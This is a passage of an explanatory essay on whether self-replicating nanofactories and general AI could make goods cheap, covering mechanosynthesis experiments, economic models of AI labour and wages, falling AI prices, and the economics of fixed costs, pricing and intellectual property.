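Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reported using the original tool on bare silicon that June. Much as Smalley had predicted, the tool left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent), and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool to favour removing silicon. They shortened its legs and replaced the germanium atom joining the carbon pair to the cage with a carbon atom, which forms a stronger bond.

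The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even after 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The largest pattern was an L-shaped gap made by removing about ten atoms. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the team removed it too, a simple form of error correction.

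Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), a commentary from a cryonics newsletter, concludes that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" were design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these limited systems. The newsletter has a stake in the answer because cryonics depends on some future means of repairing frozen bodies, but the conclusion fits the data. The tools released carbon where the team wanted it, in a vacuum, without enzymes or extra fingers. Smalley's prediction that the list of possible reactions would be very short has held up better. So far the tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, put a carbon pair on silicon and lengthen that pair once.

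### From a few atoms to a factory

A yield of 93 per cent is excellent for an experiment and hopeless for a factory. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the share of products with no errors after *n* steps is *p*^*n*. For 100 steps,

0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 per cent, roughly one product in 1,400.

Repair would greatly increase the share of perfect products. Suppose inspection reveals every failure and each repair, like each step, works 93 per cent of the time. One round of repairs would reduce failures from 7 per cent of steps to 0.49 per cent, and 61 per cent of the 100-step products would then be perfect. A second round would raise that share to 97 per cent. These assumptions are optimistic, since a chain bonded in the wrong place is probably harder to fix than a stray atom.

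Useful parts would also need far more than 100 steps. A solid diamond cube 200 nanometres wide, the size of the blocks in Phoenix's design, contains about 1.4 billion carbon atoms. Placing them in pairs would take about 700 million steps. With one uncorrected mistake per billion steps, about half of these cubes would be perfect.

A nanofactory would also need several things that the CBN papers do not demonstrate:

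- Its tools must be reloadable. Each CBN molecule delivers one carbon pair, after which the operator has to find another. A factory would have to recharge its tools from raw feedstock, millions of times over.
- Tools must work in parallel. CBN uses one at a time, whereas making a kilogram of diamond in three hours would take quadrillions.
- Products must be solid and three-dimensional. CBN has made small patterns and short chains on a surface, but no piece of diamond and no moving part.
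- The machine must handle more kinds of chemical group. CBN's next targets, according to Biostasis, include carbon pairs with hydrogen attached. Some of these have two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way round they go.
- The system must run quickly and without people. Drexler's 1992 target, which GiveWell quotes, was more than a million operations per second for each device.
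- The factory must be able to make all its own parts. CBN's microscope came from ordinary workshops, and nothing it has built could serve as a component of another one.

AI has begun to automate a simpler task, arranging molecules on a surface. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that used a microscope's tip to nudge 37 molecules into a honeycomb pattern on copper. The system learned from a numerical reward which combinations of current, voltage and speed moved a molecule to its target. The job took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move. A person still has to repair the tip occasionally.

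One move per minute is 60 million times slower than Drexler's target. At that pace, one tool placing carbon atoms two at a time would need nine and a half years to build a single arm of ten million atoms, even without mistakes. Copying would then be far slower than the yearly doubling Binder estimates for ordinary industry.

### Forecasts

Past forecasts from the field's supporters have been too early. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years. Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory. Large artificial replicators had taken 45 years to go from a hand-operated version in 1957 to an automatic one in 2002, so they added 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists first assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. A single historical interval is weak evidence for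 a forecast, though they also said the schedule depended more on funding than on technical difficulty.

In GiveWell's 2015 review, Drexler and Phoenix thought a decade might be enough to develop a form of the technology that could change society, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer. The decade has passed without the start of a large coordinated programme, so the missed date is only weak evidence against the estimate.

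They also disagreed about the route. Moriarty favoured scanning probes, the kind of instrument CBN uses. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone saw more promise in starting with biological materials such as DNA and proteins, which assemble themselves in water. Drexler hoped to move gradually from these soft machines to hard, dry ones, but Jones doubted that this could work. CBN's results therefore vindicate Drexler's chemistry, but they came from scanning probes, which he did not expect to be the quickest route.

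The economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows a full nanofactory, but in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimated that it was one to three centuries away. He guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the rest would take between 63 and 243 years. This calculation is only as good as the guess about progress so far, and Hanson asked for more expert estimates. He also objected that Drexler had given no reason to expect a sudden arrival, beyond the fact that a finished nanofactory would work fast.

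Opinion remains divided. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the engineering obstacles may be impossible to overcome in practice. Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* put the chance at 41 per cent in May 2026, but trading had been too light for the figure to carry much weight.

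A reader of Hanson's post replied that molecular manufacturing might take centuries to develop if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. Drexler now makes a related argument in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, citing an AI program for modelling and designing biological molecules.

AI would probably speed up design and analysis much more than experiments. It could design tool molecules, predict their reactions and interpret microscope images, perhaps thousands of times faster than a research team. But at a minute per operation, one microscope can perform only 1,440 operations a day, and more microscopes would help only with tests that do not depend on earlier results. Hanson's estimate of centuries could therefore be far too long once general AI exists, but a nanofactory might still not follow soon after. Until then, any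 rapid growth in production would have to come from robots and ordinary factories.

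## How general AI would remove the cost of labour and design

Even with self-replicating machines, people would have to design products, repair faults and deliver goods. Services need people even more. A nanofactory might make a hospital bed for a few dollars, but a nurse would still have to look after the patient.

In *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, a 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the economist Anton Korinek said that workers receive about two-thirds of the value the economy produces, and that services now make up most of the economy.

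General AI would remove the cost of labour by turning it into something that factories can make. A radiologist spends almost 20 years in education, and training a second one takes just as long. An AI radiologist might be expensive to develop, but its developer would pay that cost once and could then run copies on as many computers as it could get. Each additional worker would cost the price of a computer chip, or of a robot for physical jobs, plus the electricity to run it. Designers and engineers would be as easy to copy as radiologists, so new products would cost less to develop.

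Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares this change with the Industrial Revolution. Before it, land was scarce and people multiplied until most of them had barely enough to live on. Industrial economies could build machines quickly but could not build workers, so labour became the scarce input, and its earnings rose about twentyfold along with output. With general AI, he writes production as

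*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

where *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *K* ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, *L* human labour, and *M* the labour of AI and robots. *F* stands for whatever rule turns these inputs into output. Because *M* is simply added to *L*, an hour of machine work is as good as an hour of human work. Today, a country that keeps adding factories eventually runs short of people to staff them. In Korinek's equation it can build the staff as well.

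The supply of AI labour is already growing much faster than the human population, which increases by about 1 per cent a year. According to *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models, and such agents could not do everything a person can.

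### Restrepo's model of work and wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to output and wages if AI could do everything. His two main assumptions are that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that machines need as part of computing power and assumes AI can control whatever machinery the job requires.

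If people put *L* hours into a task and computers put in *Q* units of computing power, the amount of work done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *α* is the computing power needed to replace one hour of human work. It might be tiny for arithmetic and enormous for psychotherapy. Restrepo accepts that patients may value a human therapist, but he thinks that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, so he gives such work a high *α* instead of ruling out automation.

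He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if the amount stays fixed, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, housing people and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its value rising indefinitely. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

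Suppose only people repair power stations. As computing power grows, the rest of the economy expands and needs more electricity, so an hour of repair work becomes more valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the *α* units of computing power that could replace it, and firms start using AI for repairs. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People may keep doing some of this work alongside AI, but growth no longer depends on them. There may also be supplementary work that only people do, because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

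Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output grows in line with computing power. Today, more computers are of limited use without more people to work with them. In Restrepo's model, with twice the computing power, AI can do twice as much of every bottleneck task, so the human population no longer limits growth.

A worker is then worth the computing power that he or she saves. If a unit of computing power can produce goods worth *A*, then

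wage = *A* × *α*

for whichever of the worker's possible tasks has the highest *α*. An employer will not pay more than this, because AI could do the job for less. Nor can an employer pay much less, because a rival would gain by hiring the worker and putting the freed computing power to another use. The formula covers work that people and AI both do. Supplementary work that only people do must pay less than its *A* × *α*, or firms would automate it.

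### A numerical example

Suppose that a chair takes one hour of cutting and one hour of upholstery, and that any worker can do either. Without AI, 100 workers make 50 chairs an hour, and each earns half a chair an hour. Now suppose that AI can replace an hour of cutting with 1 unit of computing power and an hour of upholstery with 3 units. A chair made entirely by AI takes 4 units, so each unit is worth a quarter of a chair.

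The workers should all do upholstery, where each saves 3 units of computing power an hour. Each therefore earns 3 × ¼, or three-quarters of a chair an hour, 50 per cent more than before. Together they add the equivalent of 300 units, so total output is (*Q* + 300)/4 chairs an hour.

| Units of computing power | Chairs per hour | Wage per worker, in chairs per hour | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
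| None | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 300 | 150 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 2,700 | 750 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 299,700 | 75,000 | 0.75 | 0.1% |

Wages rise once and then stay level while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model even though nobody in the example becomes poorer. He estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, while all the world's computers combined might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total computing power.

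The workers gain because AI takes over the cutting, so they can concentrate on the work that is hardest to automate. Restrepo also proves more generally that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Workers could always produce what they used to produce in a zone without AI. If the market paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources as well as it can.

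The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose each chair also needs a plank, and the only forest yields 1,000 planks an hour. Once AI and the workers can turn more than 1,000 planks an hour into chairs, another hour of human work adds no chairs. The wage then falls towards zero, and the income goes to the owner of the forest. Workers in a zone without AI would be no better off, because they would have to bid against AI for planks.

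Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is less reassuring for workers who have only their labour to sell than for those who also own land.

The result also applies to workers as a group, so some of them could still lose a great deal. A specialist whose skill AI cannot yet copy may earn a large premium while the rest of the economy expands, then lose it once AI can do the whole job. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if computing power is the main constraint, since firms would automate each task only as they could afford to. If computing power is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, wages could drop suddenly.

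Korinek is more pessimistic about wages. In a simulation he made with Donghyun Suh, AI learns to do all human work within 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while economic growth reaches 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse begins in the third year. His results differ from Restrepo's partly because Restrepo's proof compares the future with an economy that has only human labour, whereas real workers already earn more than that by using buildings and tools. In Korinek's equation, workers would have to share these with a growing number of machines. Wages could therefore rise above today's level, but only if the supply of everything else keeps up with AI.

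### The falling price of AI work

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

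The rate of decline depends on the test and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up.

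In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. Subsidies probably explain some of it, but they cannot easily explain a trend that has lasted for years. If a company went from charging its full costs to charging a tenth of them, its price would fall tenfold, which is less than one year's fall, and it could hardly repeat this every year.

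Benchmark scores don't measure the full cost of finished work, which also involves failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result. If a report needs $10 of AI and $50 of an expert's time for checking, free AI would reduce its cost only from $60 to $50. General AI could in principle do the checking too, but only if the customer trusted it to.

Wages would not necessarily fall 13-fold if the price of AI work did. If AI came to need half as much computing power for both cutting and upholstery, a chair would take 2 units and an hour of upholstery 1.5. The upholsterer would still earn three-quarters of a chair, because chairs would have become cheaper at the same rate as the AI that competes with her. But if AI improved only at upholstery, needing 1 unit instead of 3, her wage would drop to half a chair, the level before AI. Uneven progress therefore threatens a particular group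 of workers more than fast progress across the board does.

### Labour on 20 watts

The price of AI work could fall much further before it reached a physical limit. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much power costs 0.2 cents an hour. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, more than 50,000 times as much. If engineers could build a computer as efficient as a brain, and software as capable as a skilled professional, the electricity for an hour of expert work would also cost about 0.2 cents. The computer could work all 8,760 hours of the year, producing $876,000 worth of work at $100 an hour.

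Skilled thinking on 20 watts is physically possible, because the human brain does it, but we don't know when, or whether, engineers will match it. AI could be far less efficient than the brain and still be cheap to run. A computer that used 50 times as much power would need only 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour.

At present the chip costs more than the electricity. Shulman used the example of Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 and which he thinks performs roughly as many operations a second as a brain, though it has less memory. Over four years of constant use, the purchase price comes to about 86 cents an hour. If the chip could replace a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours.

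Chips would become more expensive if everyone wanted them at once. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, had sales of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the cost of its factories in one year, it would have to more than double its prices. But even a $75,000 chip would earn back its cost in about a month of continuous work at $100 an hour.

These figures are costs, and customers might pay far more while chips were scarce. The calculation also depends on software that can do a professional's whole job. The hardware is already cheap enough to compete with skilled labour, so the main question is how soon the software will be good enough.

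### Where AI labour is not yet cheap

For some work, AI is not good enough at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that its own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The 13-fold annual fall applies only to tasks AI can already do, and Restrepo's *α* is still infinite for the rest.

Physical work is further from being automated. Korinek told Clearer Thinking that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive work, depending on the measure, so making all of it free would directly save at most a fifth of total costs. In 2024 he expected robots that could do any human task to take more than five years, though he thought general AI would probably design them if people had not. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar gap within research, where physical work is likely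 to advance proportionally less than digital work by 2030.

Shulman argues that poor control software limits robots more than poor hardware does. Industrial robots cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and he thinks one controlled by a skilled enough AI could replace several factory workers. He expects better technology to eventually let a robot pay for itself in well under a year. Physical work would therefore probably become cheap some time after mental work, but the delay could be long because somebody has to build the robots.

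Total spending on AI has also risen as its unit price has fallen. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. Much of that money pays for developing new models, so it doesn't directly measure customer spending, but it does show how much demand there is for computing power. If a buyer's spending on AI rises fourfold while the price falls 13-fold, the buyer uses 52 times as much AI, but the bill is still four times as large. Chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them exceeds supply.

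### Is general AI labour or capital?

Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production into labour, meaning workers, and capital, which includes machines, buildings and nearly everything else. AI is capital by that definition, and Korinek described it that way on the podcast. Some AI researchers think this classification leads economists to misjudge general AI.

One argument is that economists learn one set of intuitions about capital and another about labour. Capital makes workers more productive, but each extra machine is worth less if there are no extra workers to operate it. A growing population creates jobs as well as filling them, because newcomers start businesses, invent things and buy what others make, which is one reason large cities are rich. General AI could also start businesses and invent things, so an economist who treats it as an ordinary machine will wrongly assume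 that it needs a human operator. Unlike people, it would come from factories, and manufactured goods usually become cheaper as firms make more of them.

Shulman argues that the modest economic effect of past computers is poor evidence about AI that could do everything. Doubling the amount of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, whereas doubling a country's population can double its output or more once buildings and equipment catch up. He attributes the difference to the narrow range of tasks that computers could do. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the people who once worked as "computers" did by hand, but the world had limited use for more arithmetic.

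Forecasts of AI's effect on output can depend heavily on the method used. Korinek cited a prediction by the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add just 0.07 per cent a year to output over ten years. Such estimates come from multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. If AI affected 5 per cent of all work and cut its cost by 15 per cent, the total saving would be 0.75 per cent, or about 0.07 per cent a year for a decade. Korinek objects that the estimate reflects what AI could do at the time. The method is reasonable for judging a limited tool, but it has little bearing on AI that could do all work.

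One reply from economists is that their discipline already has the concepts it needs, such as human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive. Restrepo and Korinek support this reply, since both add machine labour directly to human labour and neither assumes that AI needs an operator. Korinek also suggests separating mental labour, which AI replaces, from physical labour, which robots replace. That would fit the evidence better, because AI and robots are becoming cheaper at very different rates.

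Another reply is that economists, like academics in many other fields, doubt that general AI will arrive within a decade or so. The critics answer that people routinely plan for the climate of 2050 or 2100, so even a distant arrival would deserve attention. This is a fair criticism of economists who ignore the possibility, but it does not show that those who study it are mistaken.

A third objection is that human newcomers buy food and films, while AI has no obvious wants of its own and so may add little demand. The critics respond that AI could pursue large projects, such as curing cancer, and that an economy can grow by producing for these as well as for shoppers. They are probably right about growth, but output devoted to AI's own projects would not make goods abundant for people. The objection therefore matters more for post-scarcity than for the size of the economy.

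Treating AI as labour does not settle how fast the economy would grow either. In an extended version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, which makes every unit of computing power more productive. If *g* is the growth rate of computing power, output then grows at

*g* × (1 + 1/*β*)

where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With *g* at 20 per cent a year and *β* equal to 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. That is extraordinarily fast, but the rate stays constant. Restrepo gets this result partly because he takes the growth of computing power as given. Korinek and Shulman expect AI to speed that growth up by designing better chips and building more factories, and this feedback is what could make growth accelerate.

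Korinek thinks the best argument against such an explosion is that extra intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. Shulman gives the example of weather forecasting, where even vastly more computing power would extend a detailed forecast by only a week or so. But he points out that most of his case does not depend on AI being smarter than people. A country with ten times as many workers of ordinary ability can build about ten times as much if it also has the equipment, energy and land.

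## Why a low marginal cost need not mean a low price

Self-replicating machines and general AI could make a product very cheap to produce without making it cheap to buy. Somebody still has to pay for the design, and a seller with no competitors can charge far more than the product costs to make.

Suppose a firm spends $10 million designing a bicycle helmet, and each helmet then costs $1 to make. If it charges $1 per helmet, it recovers only the cost of making them, so it loses $10 million however many it sells. To break even, it has to charge the average cost per helmet, which is $11 if it sells a million and $1.10 if it sells 100 million.

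Sales also depend on the price. Suppose four million people would buy the helmet at $1, and every extra dollar puts off 100,000 of them.

| Price | Helmets sold | Income after manufacturing costs | Profit after paying for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (marginal cost) | 4 million | $0 | −$10 million |
| $3.68 (lowest price that covers all costs) | 3.73 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $21 (most profitable price) | 2 million | $40 million | $30 million |

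A rival that copied the helmet would have no design to pay for, so it could make money at any price above $1. Buyers would benefit from the lower price, but a firm that expected to be copied would never design the helmet. A firm safe from rivals would charge $21 rather than $3.68. It would do so whatever the design cost, because $21 is the price that brings in the most money.

### Hotelling and Coase

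One solution is to have taxpayers pay the fixed cost. In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938), the American economist Harold Hotelling argued that society is best off when everything sells at marginal cost. At $3.68, about 268,000 people who value a helmet at more than the $1 it costs to make go without one, and together they lose about $360,000 worth of benefit. At $21, the loss is $20 million. Hotelling proposed covering the fixed costs of railways, waterworks, power plants and the toll bridges around New York with taxes on incomes, inheritances and the value of land.

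The British economist Ronald Coase (1946), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, replied with an imaginary market. Roads lead out from it, each with a single customer, and a carrier charges the same for a trip however much he carries. Say that a trip costs $20 and a sack of goods $2. Under Hotelling's rule, the customer would pay $2 a sack and taxpayers would pay the carrier. Coase had three objections:

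- Customers would ignore the cost of carriage when deciding where to live. The government would have to guess which of them would have paid the $20, and no sales figures would ever show whether it had guessed correctly.
- The scheme would favour people who happen to buy goods with high fixed costs. With public utilities, Coase expected the main gainers to be residents of small towns that have some of these services but not all.
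- Income tax discourages work, so raising the money would cause the same sort of loss as charging more than marginal cost.

Coase preferred a two-part price, in which the customer pays $20 for delivery and $2 for each sack. He would then buy every sack worth more than $2 to him, and nobody else would have to pay for the carrier.

This works well because each trip serves one customer. A helmet's design serves all its buyers, so it isn't obvious how much of the $10 million each should pay. Coase left such shared costs for later work, and the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) acknowledges that multi-part pricing does not avoid the problem. A two-part price also doesn't help with a product that people buy only once, because the buyer pays the sum of the two parts. Coase thought that where a seller can charge only a single price per unit, the choice between Hotelling's scheme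 and a price that covers all costs was not clear-cut.

Regulators have mostly followed Coase and now generally let utilities charge enough to recover their fixed costs, according to Duffy's *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property* (2004). Duffy argues that patents and copyrights raise the same problem, because the average cost of a design or a film keeps falling as more people use it. Other economists have revived Hotelling's idea for drugs, software and recordings, proposing that governments reward the creators and let the products sell at marginal cost. Duffy objects that a firm choosing between clerks and computers would then pay the full cost of the clerks but only part of the cost of the software, and so would buy too many computers.

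Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, agree that Coase's side won the debate, but they think the strength of each argument can depend on the industry. Coase's objection about taxes would be stronger in an economy of self-replicating machines than it was for bridges. If design became the main cost of most goods, taxpayers would pay most of the cost of manufacturing under Hotelling's scheme.

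### Hanson's five scenarios

How much of a product's cost would be fixed depends on how far the technology goes. In Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, each scenario adds an assumption to the one before:

1. Atomic precision: manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might allow smaller computers and tiny medical implants, but firms would still pay for labour, equipment, transport and design.
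2. General plants: factories that can make many kinds of product replace most specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers replaced specialised signal processors. Designing a product and switching production to it become cheaper, so products become more varied. The plants themselves cost more to design.
3. Local production: small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing and hardly ever need human help. This removes most of the cost of labour and transport. Each product still requires energy, materials, waste disposal and rent for the plant, and there are fixed costs for design and for setting up the plant. Marketing and regulation add to both kinds of cost.
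4. Over-capacity: local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. Using one then costs almost nothing beyond the energy, materials and waste disposal, again with some marketing and regulation. Fixed costs make up most of the total.
5. Self-reproduction: a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson treats this as one way to reach over-capacity, perhaps suddenly, which could give the first company or army to manage it a large advantage.

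In the fourth scenario, goods come to resemble software before any machine copies itself, because of idle capacity. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), Hanson noted that most factories already have a fairly low marginal cost when they run below capacity. But they usually run near capacity, so making one more product means giving up another.

The post also gives a reason to expect only a modest effect on prices. Hanson estimated that manufacturing accounts for about 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods, and that equipment accounts for about a third of manufacturing costs. On those figures, free equipment would take about $5 off a $100 pair of shoes. General AI could reduce many of the other costs, but self-replicating machines alone would not.

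In the over-capacity scenario, Hanson expects firms to price most consumer goods as they price software and music, and perhaps to sell them in large bundles. Suppose one household would pay $8,000 a year for a catalogue of clothing designs and $2,000 for a catalogue of furniture designs, while another would pay the reverse. If the seller charges $8,000 for each catalogue, each household buys one and the seller gets $16,000. If the seller offers both together for $10,000, both households buy and it gets $20,000. Bundling is more profitable here because the households have different tastes and a second catalogue costs almost nothing to supply.

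Hanson imagines households spending most of their income on "lifestyle packages" that cover clothes, furniture, food and cars. Customers would pay separately for energy and materials, so this would be a two-part price like Coase's. Another coat would be nearly free to a family, but the family would have little money left after paying for its package.

To charge such high prices, the sellers of designs would have to merge or act together, and stop customers from sharing. Hanson notes that cruise ships can offer unlimited food partly because passengers are cut off from everyone else. Music has already moved to bundles, but a streaming subscription takes only a small part of most people's income, partly because competing services offer much the same songs.

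### Patents, licences and locked machines

Freitas imagined a household nanofactory that costs $10 to make and sells for $4,400. It could keep that price only if it were barred from copying itself. He expected manufacturers of every kind to resist a self-copying version, because it would threaten the sales of all their products. He compared them to seed companies, which stay in business partly by selling farmers new seed each season even though plants reproduce.

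Governments may also require locks, for reasons other than profit. Freitas expected them to stop the machines from making weapons and contraband, and to require inspections and insurance. He thought they might also ban equipment for making the machine's raw material out of air, because a small enough system of this kind could multiply in the wild. A government that bans self-copying for safety also helps the manufacturer keep its price high, even if it doesn't intend to.

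The machine's price is 440 times its production cost, but the markup adds only 10 cents to each kilogram of goods. Control over designs could cost households much more. Freitas mentions an alternative in which the manufacturer gives the machine away, as phone companies do with handsets, and charges a subscription for the instructions needed to make anything with it. If the machine accepted only approved designs, its manufacturer could also shut out cheaper ones. Hanson similarly expects that any company owning the technical standards for home factories would have a commanding position, like those of Intel and Microsoft in personal computers.

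For a limited time, patents and copyrights let the owner of a design stop others from copying it. This gives the helmet firm a way to recover its $10 million, but it may also let the firm charge $21 when $3.68 would be enough. Competing helmets usually limit what it can charge, and Duffy argues that most such rights give their owners much less power than the word "monopoly" suggests.

The law can also keep a product expensive for reasons unrelated to the cost of design. Beebe (2019), in *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society*, describes a 1955 American case about the Atmos, a $175 clock wound by changes in air pressure. A competitor sold an electric lookalike for $30. Buyers knew it was not an Atmos, but the court stopped the sales because visitors to a buyer's home might think it was, giving him prestige he had not paid for. Beebe expects that in a world of cheap copies, people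 will increasingly use the law this way to keep some things rare. But Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected Louis Vuitton's claim against a cheaper watch with a similar flower pattern.

### The case for free designs

The writer Jeremy Rifkin thinks that competition will defeat these attempts to keep prices up. In *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* (2014), he argues that firms cut their marginal costs to win customers and will eventually have almost nothing left to charge for. He expects a "Collaborative Commons", in which people make and share things, to become the main way of organising economic life in most of the world by 2050. Markets would survive for goods that still cost a significant amount to make.

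Rifkin's first example in *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014) is Napster, a service that let millions of people share music for free starting in 1999. His other examples include free online university courses and hobbyists who print their own products from recycled plastic.

Some of these examples have low marginal costs but high fixed costs. An online course costs almost nothing per extra student, but somebody pays the lecturer. Rifkin concedes that solar and wind equipment is "somewhat pricey", and the owner has to recover that expense even though sunshine is free. He responds to the problem of up-front costs by arguing that millions of people already create software, entertainment and designs together without needing to recoup anything. Open-source software shows that this can work on a large scale, although companies pay many of the programmers who write it. Rifkin also says that the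 resulting surge in creativity at least equals that of twentieth-century capitalism, but he offers no measurement to support this.

In *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2014), the legal scholar Mark Lemley describes intellectual property as artificial scarcity, created so that people can charge for ideas that everyone could otherwise use. Copyright owners brought 50,000 lawsuits and won stricter laws, yet failed to stop online piracy. Under the standard theory, creative work should then have declined, but people produced more works of every type than ever before, often by several orders of magnitude. Lemley concludes that many people create for its own sake, and that the cheaper creating becomes, the less they need the incentive of a legal monopoly. He expects 3D printing, robotics and synthetic biology to extend this to physical goods.

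His evidence is strong for songs and videos, which one person can make at home and which do no harm if they are bad. It is weaker for medicines and aircraft, whose developers spend large sums before they know whether the product works. A count of works is also weak evidence of whether people still make the expensive ones.

3D printers are a closer comparison with Freitas's nanofactory, because some of them can make many of their own parts. According to *Gary North on the 3D Printing Threat to Patent Law* (2022), from C4SIF, a group that campaigns against intellectual property, the cheapest printer once cost $20,000, and an open-source one now costs $160. By 2020 there were more than 2.5 million printable designs. The $160 printer may not be as good as the $20,000 one, and a printer still needs motors and electronics from elsewhere. Even so, the example counts against Freitas's assumption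 that a machine able to copy itself would never reach the market. Once a workable design is public, a firm can make money selling copies at a small markup, even if it would never have paid to develop the machine.

### When AI makes design cheap

Rifkin's and Lemley's arguments rely largely on volunteers to create designs. General AI could create them without volunteers or a large budget. Mehra (2016), in *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World*, had already noted claims that the fixed costs of software, music and video were falling along with the cost of copying them.

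If AI cut the cost of designing the helmet from $10 million to $100,000, the lowest price that covered all costs would fall from $3.68 to about $1.03. The most profitable price for a firm without competitors would still be $21. Cheap design would lower that price only by attracting competitors. With $40 million a year at stake, for example, many firms would spend $100,000 to design their own helmet. A broad patent could keep them out, as could a home factory that accepts only its manufacturer's designs. Cheap design therefore largely solves the problem of recovering costs, but it solves the problem of market power only where the law and the machines allow competing designs.

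Some fixed costs, such as crash-testing a helmet, would also fall more slowly than the cost of design. Suppose that $3 million of the original $10 million paid for testing and regulatory approval, and that AI made only the other $7 million a hundred times cheaper. The fixed cost would then be $3.07 million and the break-even price $1.78. The helmet would still be cheap because millions of buyers would share the fixed cost. A product with the same fixed cost but only 10,000 buyers would have to sell for at least $308.

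Testing would therefore especially hinder products for small groups, such as medicines for rare diseases, and designs made for one person. Regulators could help by approving a method of design instead of each product, and computer simulation could replace some crash tests. But design work cannot show in a week whether a drug causes harm after five years. Hanson pointed out in 2003 that fully automatic production might even make design harder, because the instructions must work without people on hand to fix problems.

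Cheaper design would also make Hotelling's proposal more practical. A government or charity could pay $100,000 for a helmet design and publish it, so that anyone could make the helmet for $1. Coase's objection that officials cannot know what people want would still apply, but each bad guess would waste $100,000 instead of $10 million, and taxes could be lower. Bad guesses would still be expensive for medicines that need years of trials.

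## What happens when only part of the economy becomes cheap

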